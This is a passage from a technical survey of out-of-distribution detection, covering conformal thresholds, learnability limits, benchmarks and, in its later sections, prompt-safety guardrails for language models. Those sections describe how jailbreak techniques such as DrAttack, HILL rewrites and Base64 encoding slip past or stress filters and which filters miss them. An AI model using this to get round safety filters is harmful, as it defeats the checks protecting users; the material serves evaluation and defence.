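The unknown inputs so far were ordinary images, not ones designed to fool the detector. Someone who knows the network can search for a small change to an image that moves its features into the accepted region. Training against noise makes such searches harder near the noise images but does not guarantee that they fail.

A certified detector comes with a proof. Suppose the system accepts feature vectors within $r$ of a centre, and a rejected input has features at distance $s$ from it. If the network satisfies the upper limit $L_2$, any change to the input smaller than

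$$\frac{s - r}{L_2}$$

leaves it rejected. For $s = 8$, $r = 5$ and $L_2 = 2$, this covers all changes smaller than 1.5. For $L_2 = 58$, as in the table with $\alpha = 0.5$, it covers only changes smaller than 0.05. Meinke and Hein's guarantee for balls around noise images is of the same local kind. No such certificate exists for an unknown input that the system already accepts, such as the dogs whose features match those of cats.

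The lower limit $L_1$ offers a broader promise, that every accepted input lies near the known data. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both limits into the network's design and uses it in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty. If the matrix $W_c$ shrinks no vector by more than a factor $s_c$, any two inputs that DUQ accepts for class $c$ with a score of at least $t$ lie within

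$$\frac{2\sigma\sqrt{2n\ln(1/t)}}{s_c L_1}$$

of each other. $W_c$ must not drop any directions either, because $s_c$ would then be zero.

This guarantee is hard to make useful for photographs. Suppose each image has $n = 3{,}072$ pixel values between 0 and 1, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $t = 0.5$. If $s_c L_1 = 0.1$, accepted images lie within 131 of each other, but no two images are more than 55.4 apart, so the guarantee excludes nothing. If $s_c L_1 = 1$, the limit is 13. When pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated photographs are typically about 20 apart, even if both show dogs, so the detector could not accept both. Raising the limit to 20 would allow both, but the guarantee could no longer exclude a typical photograph of anything else.

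## Where to put the threshold, and what can be guaranteed

Every method described so far produces a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold that turns it into a decision. Most developers choose it using known examples held out of training. Training examples would make the threshold too strict, because the method has already fitted them. With a nearest-neighbour score and $k = 1$, for example, every training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

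### Thresholds from held-out examples

The simplest rule is to reject any input that scores above the 95th percentile of the held-out scores. With 20 held-out examples, this threshold is the 19th smallest score. A new known input is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, and the system rejects it if it lands in the top two. The false rejection rate therefore averages 2/21, or 9.5%, instead of 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures in robots' attempts at tasks, uses an uncorrected quantile of this kind and treats its error level as approximate.

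Conformal prediction corrects the error by counting the new input along with the held-out examples, which form the calibration set. If their scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the new input $x$ gets the p-value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

and the system rejects it if $p(x)$ is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$. With 999 calibration examples and a limit of 5%, it rejects an input when at most 49 of them score at least as high. A known input has 50 chances in 1,000 of landing that high in the ranking, so the false rejection rate averages exactly 5% (ties can only lower it). The robot controller of Sun and colleagues uses the same formula to decide which movements to correct.

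The average false rejection rate cannot always match the limit $\alpha$ exactly. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) shows that with $n$ calibration examples, the rate is at least $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor/(n+1)$ and at most $\alpha$. With 18 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, so a system with a 5% limit accepts every input, and its boundary is open whichever score it uses.

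### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for any score, however poor, but only on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has just one. With 99 calibration examples and a limit of 5%, about one developer in six ends up with a false rejection rate above 7%. With 999 examples, fewer than one in 100 do. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) constructs stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of developers, though they sometimes detect fewer outliers.

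They also show that p-values from the same calibration set tend to be too high or too low together. Fisher's test, a standard way to check whether a batch contains any outlier, assumes the p-values are independent. When the batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

The guarantee also averages over known inputs. A system could reject every member of a class that makes up 3% of known inputs and still stay within the 5% limit. Calibrating each class separately prevents this, but needs at least 19 held-out examples per class. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes a harder version of the problem in software that flags AI-written essays. Human writing varies from student to student, and the developer does not know the distribution of any one student's writing, so a low average rate of false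 flags offers little protection to a student who writes unusually.

These guarantees assume that calibration examples and future known inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A new camera or a change in the patient population can break this assumption. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a failure alarm on robots' successful attempts at familiar tasks and acknowledges that the assumption holds only approximately on new tasks.

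Adding more thresholds also breaks the limit on false rejections. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) requires an input to pass three detectors, each calibrated separately to limit false rejections to 5%. Together they reject about 14% of known inputs if their errors are independent, and could reject up to 15%.

A developer can recalibrate when conditions change, but the new inputs arrive without labels and some may be unknown. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) first estimates the unknown share. Known inputs have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if 45,000 of 100,000 inputs have p-values above 0.5, about 90,000 are known. The method adds a safety margin to the remaining 10%, for an upper estimate of about 11% unknown. If at least 89% of the stream is known, a threshold that rejects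 no more than 0.05 × 0.89 = 4.45% of the whole stream rejects at most 5% of the known inputs. But if 10% of the stream is unknown, this threshold accepts more than half of the unknown inputs.

### No such limit on false acceptance

A system that ignores its input and rejects 5% of everything at random satisfies the conformal guarantee, but it also accepts 95% of unknown inputs. A better score usually rejects more of them, but the calibration set cannot show how many more.

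Suppose the right-hand class in the two-class example is the only known class, and the score is the distance from (2, 0). Calibration puts the threshold near 2.45. The system then accepts essentially all of an unknown class clustered tightly around (2, 1) and none of one clustered tightly around (2, 50), even though the calibration scores are the same in both cases. The proof by Zhang and colleagues that some assumption about unknown inputs is unavoidable therefore applies to the threshold as well as the score.

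If the unknown distribution is fixed, there is an exact limit on what any detector can achieve. The total variation distance between two distributions, as *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines it, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that a system rejects. The detection rate is the probability of $A$ among unknown inputs, and the false rejection rate is its probability among known ones. Since $A$ is one of the sets in the definition,

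$$P_{\text{out}}(A) - P_{\text{in}}(A) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{out}}, P_{\text{in}}).$$

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same bound to limit the whole ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under the curve (AUROC) therefore cannot exceed $\tfrac12 + T - \tfrac12 T^2$, where $T$ is the total variation distance.

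Suppose the unknown class has the same round shape as the right-hand class but a different centre. These are the detection rates when the system rejects 5% of known inputs:

| Distance between centres | Total variation | Upper limit from the bound | Best possible test | Distance from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 43% | 26% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 73% | 64% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 92% | 91% | 77% |

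The best possible test measures only how far an input lies in the direction of the unknown class, but the developer would have to know that direction in advance. The distance score treats every direction equally and catches fewer inputs from that class.

The bound applies to whatever the detector receives. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) points out that when software monitors AI agents through a few selected variables, no alarm rule can separate healthy runs from failing ones if they look the same in those variables. The same holds for a classifier's features and for a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows how to build several different distributions that all produce the same scores, by moving probability between inputs that share a score. Suppose every unknown input lies directly above (2, 0), and the distances from that point have the same distribution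 as for known inputs. The two groups have a total variation distance of 1, since known inputs almost never fall exactly on that line. But their distance scores have identical distributions, so the detection rate equals the false rejection rate at every threshold.

### When detection can be learned

These limits apply to a fixed pair of distributions. Learning theory studies whether some algorithm, given enough known examples, is certain to approach the best achievable error.

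*Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gave the first bound of this kind for open set recognition trained without unknown inputs. Its algorithm generates extra inputs from a distribution that the developer chooses to cover the known data. It estimates how dense the known data are at each extra input, relative to the chosen distribution, and treats the inputs where this ratio is close to zero as unknown. A network then trains on both the known examples and the extra inputs. With $n$ examples, the estimation error shrinks at close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 times as many examples cut it to about a tenth.

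The result depends on two main assumptions. Real unknown inputs must fall only where the auxiliary data have some density, and the family of classifiers must contain one that separates known from unknown without error. A classifier that is perfect on the auxiliary data is then also perfect on the real unknown inputs. This guarantee does not hold for an imperfect classifier. If it accepts 1% of the auxiliary unknowns, it could accept every real unknown input, because they might all lie within that 1%.

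Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper. One algorithm must approach the lowest possible error at a single rate for all pairs of distributions in a given collection, whereas the 2021 definition lets the number of examples depend on the pair. They prove that no algorithm can do this if the collection contains every pair, because known and unknown inputs may overlap. Suppose known inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and unknown ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Accepting everything is perfect if all inputs are known, and rejecting everything is almost perfect if nearly all are unknown. No single rule is close to perfect in both cases, and the proportions cannot be learned from the training data.

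Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this second impossibility result for families of classifiers that have a finite VC dimension, can reject any given point and can accept infinitely many points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in the plane and finite for ordinary neural networks. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $10^{7398}$ possible images, so the result is of little practical use.

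The same paper also has a more useful positive result for cases where only finitely many known distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, a single classifier is near-optimal both on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution in the collection. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect a universal algorithm.

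Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, weaken the requirement by letting the number of examples depend on the distributions. They show that learning can still fail when known and unknown inputs don't overlap. A finite sample leaves infinitely many places between the known examples where unknown inputs could fall, so an algorithm must either risk accepting them or reject most of the known class. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unknown, no rule keeps its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every case. With 10% unknown inputs, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of accepting everything.

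The result changes if the gap has a known size. If every unknown input lies more than $\tau$ from every point where known inputs can occur, a system can accept a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example. It then never accepts an unknown input, and its false rejection rate approaches zero as the number of examples grows. This is the nearest-neighbour rule with $k = 1$ and a radius justified by the gap. If the region of known inputs also has a known maximum diameter, Garov and Chaudhuri can set the number of examples in advance. That number can be enormous. A cube $10\tau$ wide in 100 dimensions has room for $10^{100}$ points more than $\tau$ apart, and in the worst case an example at one of them gives no information about the others.

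### What extra knowledge buys

The gap is an assumption about how unknown inputs are distributed, and weaker assumptions also work. Garov and Chaudhuri assume instead that the density of unknown inputs is smooth, so it can't change abruptly. Because this density is zero where the known inputs lie, it must stay small nearby, and therefore small balls around the training examples admit few unknown inputs.

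Assumptions about the shape of the known region can help too. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from examples of one class when the true region belongs to a given family. The natural algorithm accepts the intersection of all regions in the family that contain the examples. It never accepts an outsider, because the true region is one of those intersected. The method succeeds exactly when the family of all finite intersections has a finite VC dimension. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, and the algorithm returns the smallest one around the examples. Half-planes are easy to learn with counterexamples, but the method fails on them because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides.

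Ben-David and colleagues also solve the case where the learned region must belong to the family. The algorithm may have to choose at random among regions that contain the examples, so that it rarely accepts any particular outsider. They report that earlier work showed how to learn every family with a finite VC dimension, including half-planes, for distributions that meet a mild smoothness condition.

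Examples of real unknown inputs provide information that no amount of known data can. The oldest way to use them is to train the classifier with an extra "none of these" class, but *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) argues that covering the diversity of such a class would require a much more complex model. Hendrycks and colleagues instead train a classifier to spread its confidence evenly across the known classes when it is given images from a large collection of other images. Both methods help most reliably on inputs similar to the unknown examples used in training, as Hein and colleagues found when they trained on noise.

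*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) excludes observed unknowns from the accepted region by construction. Its method describes the conditions under which a system, such as one on an aircraft, may operate. It places a Gaussian bump on each known example, combines the bumps into a score between 0 and 1, and accepts conditions that score above a conformal threshold. If an observed unknown scores too high, the method repeatedly shrinks the bump that contributes most to its score. Suppose one bump has standard deviation 1, the threshold is 0.2, and an unknown at distance 1 may score at most 0.1. Halving the variance three times lowers the unknown's score from 0.61 to 0.02 and the accepted radius from 1.79 to 0.63. The bump shrinks in all directions, so the method may also reject known conditions on the far side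 unless other examples cover them.

A developer can also use held-out unknowns to set the threshold, reversing the roles in the conformal formula to limit false acceptances instead of false rejections. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses a similar approach to control the share of fires that a camera alarm misses. The limit covers only future unknowns that are exchangeable with the collected ones, and the developer no longer controls the false rejection rate. For the unknown class at distance 3 from the known class in the table above, accepting only 5% of unknown inputs requires a radius of about 1.59, which rejects 28% of known inputs.

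### How many rejected inputs are really unknown

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if unknown inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unknown, a detector that catches 95% of them and rejects 5% of known inputs would reject 95 unknown inputs and 495 known ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Known | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
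| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 rejected inputs, or 16%, are unknown. If 10% of inputs were unknown, about 68% of the same system's rejections would be correct. With 1% unknown, the false rejection rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half of the rejected inputs to be unknown. Accepted inputs are almost always known, since only 5 of the 9,410 are unknown.

A developer whose staff must review every rejection can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the share of rejected inputs that are known. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs and rejects the inputs with the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this share is at most $q$ on average, even though all the p-values use the same calibration set.

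For the 10,000 inputs above and $q = 10\%$, at least 100 inputs must reach the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.001 with 999 calibration examples. If 95 unknown inputs score above every calibration example, about 10 known inputs will too, and the procedure rejects all 105. If only 60 unknown inputs score that high, it rejects nothing. With 9,999 calibration examples, ten inputs that outscore all of them would be enough.

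## What experiments comparing the methods have found

Calibrating a method on known inputs limits false rejections, but measuring how many unknown inputs it accepts requires testing it on such inputs. The method can look excellent or useless depending on which unknown inputs the testers choose. In one comparison of text detectors, the Mahalanobis distance method accepted 0.2% of one set of unknown texts and 92% of another.

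### Artificial regions

Artificial regions give the cleanest tests because researchers know the right answer at every point. Christensen and colleagues, whose method places a Gaussian bump on each known example, compared it with six standard methods on five such regions. Four are two-dimensional: a square with one corner cut off, a ring, a pair of discs, and a banana-shaped strip. The fifth is a five-dimensional cube trimmed by a plane and a ball. For each region, they drew 1,000 known examples evenly from the inside and 100,000 test points evenly from a box twice as wide in every direction as the square or cube.

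They measured how well each method ranked points inside the true region above points outside it, using the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted points that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of inside points that the method accepts. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of test points that lie inside, which ranges from 0.19 for the trimmed square to about 0.02 in five dimensions.

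| Method | Trimmed square | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian bumps (Christensen and colleagues) | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Distance to the fifth neighbour | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
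| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
| Isolation forest | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.675 |

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the examples. It is closed, but it covers the empty space between the two discs and inside the curve of the banana. The one-class machine did equally badly on the banana, although a Gaussian kernel can trace that shape if its width is small enough. The researchers chose the machine's settings by the average margin on the training examples, without counterexamples, which probably resulted in a poor width.

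The kernel density estimate scored highest on the banana-shaped data, but its score fell to 0.692 in five dimensions. It probably fell because the researchers chose the bandwidth by how well the estimate fitted its own training examples, which favours very narrow bumps.

An isolation forest is the only method in the table that can have an open boundary. It splits the data at random values of single features and treats a point as strange if it takes few splits to isolate. All the splits lie within the range of the training data, so the score stops changing once a point moves past that range. If the forest accepts a point there, it accepts everything farther out in the same direction. This could hardly worsen its result in the test, because the box ended a short way beyond the regions.

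### A good ranking with a bad threshold

In five dimensions, the method of Christensen and colleagues ranked points about as well as the other methods, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 it accepted 86.4% of the outside points. Within the test box, the accepted region was about 40 times as large as the true one. The boundary was still closed, because every bump fades to zero.

The failure comes from the way the bumps add up. If $\alpha_i(x)$ is the height of bump $i$ at the point $x$, the combined score is

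$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big).$$

If 50 bumps each reach a height of only 0.02 at some point, the score there is $1 - 0.98^{50} = 0.64$, so the system accepts the point even though it is far out on the slope of every bump. The width of the bumps was a multiple of the typical gap between neighbouring examples, and the number of examples within that distance grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With 1,000 examples, cutting the multiple from 2.63 to 0.75 raised the overlap between the accepted and true regions (their shared volume divided by their combined volume) from less than 0.03 to 0.645.

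Calibration also corrected the threshold without changing the bumps. With thresholds set on held-out known examples to reject 1%, 5% or 10% of known inputs, the method rejected between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points on the trimmed square, the ring and the five-dimensional region. In five dimensions, the thresholds that worked were very close to 1 and would be hard to guess.

The same study includes a practical case, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending. The researchers built a region from 622,110 recorded states of the system, with a 10% limit on false rejections, and compared it with the conditions the system was designed for. Over 99% of the test points that the region accepted were within the design conditions. However, it rejected 41% of the test points that met those conditions, because the 10% limit applied only to recorded inputs and the records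 didn't cover large parts of the design conditions.

Christensen and colleagues also removed all states with small vertical separation shortly before the aircraft would meet, leaving a gap in the data that they treated as unknown. The convex hull of the remaining states accepted 54.7% of held-out states from the gap. The bumps accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when the method was also given examples from the gap to exclude. The study did not test neural detectors or how well the region works when conditions change after the data are collected.

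### Photographs

Nobody knows the true region for photographs of dogs, so image tests can only check how well a method separates known collections from unknown ones. *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the leaderboard page of OpenOOD, reports more than 100 papers on the problem in six years and concludes that inconsistent set-ups had left it unclear which methods worked. OpenOOD covers 40 methods on six benchmarks. Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, added ImageNet and large pretrained networks such as DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures.

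OpenOOD separates "near" unknowns, which resemble the known classes, from "far" ones, which are a different kind of image. For ImageNet classifiers, one near set contains other ImageNet categories and one far set contains textures. The division is based on what the images show, so a far image is not necessarily farther from the training data in pixel values.

Two pages of Wizwand, a website that collects published results, show the CIFAR-100 part of the benchmark as of April 2026: *OOD Detection on OpenOOD CIFAR-100 (Near-OOD)* and *OOD Detection on OpenOOD CIFAR-100 Far-OOD*. These are the AUROCs of five of the listed methods:

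| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Functional attribution (offline version) | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.587 | 0.694 |

On near unknowns, the first three scores are within 0.007 of one another, although only the nearest-neighbour score closes the boundary in feature space. On far unknowns, the nearest-neighbour score does better than the other two. Functional attribution does best on far unknowns but worse than plain confidence on near ones, so a single overall ranking would hide the difference.

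The Mahalanobis distance, which has a closed boundary, comes last in both columns. It also comes last in the ImageNet results that *RankOOD* (2025) lists for comparison with a newer method. The average error rate on near unknowns was 54.8% for softmax confidence, 63.5% for OpenMax and 79.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. On far unknowns the rates were 35.4%, 33.1% and 61.7%. OpenMax's correction for outliers helped slightly on far unknowns and hurt on near ones.

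These rankings hold for the networks in the benchmark, but the Mahalanobis distance did far better than confidence on some of the networks discussed earlier, so its poor results here reflect the features as well as the score. The benchmark also allows tuning each method's settings on a validation set that contains some unknown images, which a developer may not have.

### A better classifier, or a better boundary?

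Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, had already questioned whether special methods were needed. They found that a network's ability to reject unknown classes was strongly correlated with its accuracy on known ones across training objectives, architectures and datasets, including ImageNet. They then improved an ordinary classifier's accuracy on known classes and used its maximum logit as the score, which matched or beat the best published results on several benchmarks. When they gave the leading special method the same improvements, the two differed only marginally.

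A new method may therefore appear to beat the baseline partly because it runs on a better-trained network. But a correlation across networks does not guarantee that any one accurate network will handle unfamiliar inputs well, as Li and colleagues' test with dogs showed.

An open rule can compete with closed ones because of where the test inputs lie. The two-class example shows how. Suppose the unknown class has the same round shape as the known ones, with standard deviation 1. The AUROC of each score then depends on the centre of the unknown class:

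| Centre of the unknown class | Softmax confidence | Distance to the nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| (2, 3) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| (2, 50) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The open rule outperforms the closed rule when the unknown class lies between the known classes, because the classifier's output for its members is ambiguous. But the open rule does no better than chance when the unknown class is shifted away from the known classes in a direction the classifier ignores.

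Near unknowns in image benchmarks often resemble the case in the first row. A network that has never seen a wolf may find some features of one dog breed and some of another, and so spread its confidence between them. Irrelevant features also make distance less informative. The benchmarks use ordinary photographs, which are nothing like the scaled-up noise that Hein and colleagues used to produce high confidence, so they hardly test the region where open and closed boundaries differ most.

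### Accepting only prompts that resemble safe ones

Closed regions are harder to use on text. Companies that run language models often place a filter, or guardrail, in front of them to catch harmful prompts. Most of these filters learn from examples of both harmful and safe prompts. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3, a filter that is trained only on safe prompts and rejects any prompt that does not resemble them.

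T3 passes each prompt through three embedding models, which turn texts with similar meanings into nearby vectors of length 1. It draws a ball around each safe example that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the safe examples, and computes four numbers for a new prompt:

- Precision is 1 if the prompt falls inside at least one safe example's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of those balls that contain the prompt, divided by $k$ times the number of safe examples.
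- Recall uses a ball around the prompt itself, which reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the *other prompts being tested*. It is the share of safe examples inside that ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the prompt's own ball contains any safe example, and 0 otherwise.

Using only the first number would give a nearest-neighbour rule with a separate radius for each example. With three embedding models, each prompt yields 12 numbers. Ganguly and colleagues then fit either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to these numbers for safe prompts, and reject prompts that the fitted model scores as unusual.

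Recall and coverage make the verdict on a prompt depend on the other prompts in the test. If the test contains thousands of similar hateful tweets, each tweet's nearest neighbours are other tweets, so its ball is small and contains no safe examples. Among a few varied everyday requests, the same tweet would have a larger ball, which might contain several. When Ganguly and colleagues used only precision and density, the error on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. In use, the other prompts would be whatever people happened to send at the time.

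### The reported error rates

The safe corpus holds about 40,000 prompts. The main text of the paper names three sources, the instruction collections Alpaca and Dolly and the OpenAssistant conversations. An appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf dialogues. The comparison covers several filters trained on harmful examples, including DuoGuard, PolyGuard and Google's Perspective API. These are the errors at 95%, in per cent, for some of the tests:

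| Source of the harmful prompts | T3, mixture | T3, one-class | Perspective | PolyGuard | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (social media posts) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 75.2 |
| Davidson (tweets) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 10.7 | 22.2 | 61.7 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 20.8 | 17.2 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 67.4 |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 15.8 | 17.3 | 95.6 | 66.5 | 93.3 |
| BeaverTails (mostly plain questions) | 78.5 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
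| XSTest (short questions) | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.8 | 87.1 | 78.1 |

Ganguly and colleagues highlight T3's 2.0% error on OffensEval, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, which they describe as the best baseline. But Perspective had a lower error than DuoGuard on the same test, 51.7%, and it did better than T3 on CivilComments.

The published definition of the error is the share of safe prompts that the filter flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but the published numbers do not fit it. In a test on the OR-Bench collection with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, T3's error is 22.17%. That is 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives it, since 332 would be 22.13% and 333 would be 22.20%. Another test has 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts and an error of 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46. The program therefore seems to have set the threshold to accept 95% of safe prompts and measured the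 share of harmful ones that got through.

On that reading, the 2.0% is a miss rate, and every filter in the table has a false alarm rate of about 5%. T3 still leads on OffensEval, since a lower figure is better either way. But if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about 98% of the prompts T3 flagged would be harmless.

### Harm or style?

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts come from one collection and the safe ones from another. The safe prompts are requests to an assistant, such as instructions to summarise or explain something, while OffensEval and Davidson consist of social media posts. A filter that rejected every tweet would therefore do very well on those two datasets. T3's results were also nearly perfect on prompts that break rules for computer code or personnel departments, with an AUROC above 0.995, but T3 may have rejected these prompts because their subject was unfamiliar.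 Testing filters on both harmless and hateful tweets would show whether they detect hate or only recognise tweets.

T3's results by prompt type suggest that its performance depends a good deal on the style of the prompts. It outperforms other methods most on tweets and on AdvBench's blunt commands. On BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful prompts are worded much like ordinary questions, it misses about four in five or more of them, and at least one filter trained on harmful examples does better on each dataset.

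Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and harmful prompts. The one-class version had an error of 36.6% on the human-labelled part, against 76.9% for PolyGuard. This does not settle the question, because they took the safe half of the test from their usual corpus instead of from WildGuardMix. They also counted a prompt as harmful if WildGuardMix marked it as adversarial, even when it asked for nothing harmful. A filter that reacts to the wording of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) is therefore scored as correct when it rejects those prompts.

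Two experiments took the safe and harmful text from the same source. In the first, Ganguly and colleagues used hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people compared pairs of replies, and treated the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Every method scored an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. The researchers attribute this to the data, because the preferred replies also contain profanity and the two replies in a pair are almost identical. This explanation is reasonable, and a rejected reply may only have been less helpful, not harmful. The result still shows that resemblance to safe text does not help identify harmful text when both come from the same source and look alike.

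The second is OR-Bench, which collects harmless prompts that language models often refuse because they sound dangerous. T3 had 3,500 such prompts to train on, so it did not have to rely on its general corpus. The mixture version missed 22.2% of the harmful prompts and the one-class version 25.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard, 43.5% for DuoGuard and 53.2% for PolyGuard. T3 can therefore learn to accept harmless prompts that sound dangerous if a developer first collects thousands of them. The experiment does not measure how many of these prompts T3 would reject if it were trained only on its general corpus.

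T3 did, however, detect harmful prompts from the HILL attack with an AUROC of 0.98. HILL rewrites harmful requests as innocent-sounding questions from a student. But there were only 46 such prompts, and rewriting them all the same way may have given them a recognizable style. All of these figures come from T3's developers. They conclude that the method works if the safe corpus is well chosen and safe and harmful text occupy separate areas, and they suggest combining it with a model that reasons about intent in borderline cases.

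### Filters that learn from harmful prompts

Filters trained on both safe and harmful prompts have the opposite weakness. They learn how the two differ, so they can separate prompts that look alike, but their boundary gives little information about kinds of harm missing from training.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, measured the effect by training a filter on one labelled collection and testing it on others. Trained on AEGIS2.0, their largest version scored 87.5 out of 100 on new prompts from that collection, 79.0 on WildGuardMix and 70.0 on ToxicChat. Trained on WildGuardMix, it scored 87.7 there, 81.6 on AEGIS2.0 and 61.7 on ToxicChat. Part of the drop is due to ToxicChat being harder, since their simpler models reached only about 75 to 77 on it even when trained on it. The safe and harmful prompts in each collection come from the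 same source, so differences in style are less likely to inflate these scores than T3's.

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) found that catching a new kind of harmful prompt can require a much lower threshold. They use an embedding model much like T3's, but train ordinary two-class classifiers on its output, with 30,568 safe and harmful prompts from five sources. One of these is a logistic regression, whose boundary is a plane and therefore open. The filter caught 95.9% of harmful prompts overall. It caught every prompt hidden in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, because an earlier step decodes them. Prompts from DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and hides it in a harmless template, got much lower harm scores. To catch them, the threshold had to be lowered from 0.25 to 0.03, at the risk of blocking more ordinary prompts.

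### Summaries, translations and machine sounds

T3 reduces each text to one vector per embedding model. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) studies what information this step loses. A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and the usual method averages these vectors and applies the Mahalanobis distance to the average. Suppose each known text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unknown text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

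AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction $w$, a token with vector $z_s$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_s}$, so tokens that point along $w$ count for more. A text's distance is the squared difference along $w$ between its weighted average and that of the whole training set, summed over many directions. With $\beta = 0$ and as many directions as dimensions, this is the Mahalanobis distance. Training minimizes the distances of known texts, with $\log\|w\|^2$ subtracted for each direction to prevent the kind of collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD.

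The researchers tested it on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known articles, these percentages of unknown texts got through:

| Method | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Other news | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.4 | 88.5 | 51.3 | 3.1 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
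| AP-OOD | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Almost any method can distinguish a chat from a news article. AP-OOD's advantage comes almost entirely from the harder case of news from another publisher. It used no unknown texts in training. Adding some improved it further, though Hofmann and colleagues warn that badly chosen ones can put the boundary in the wrong place.

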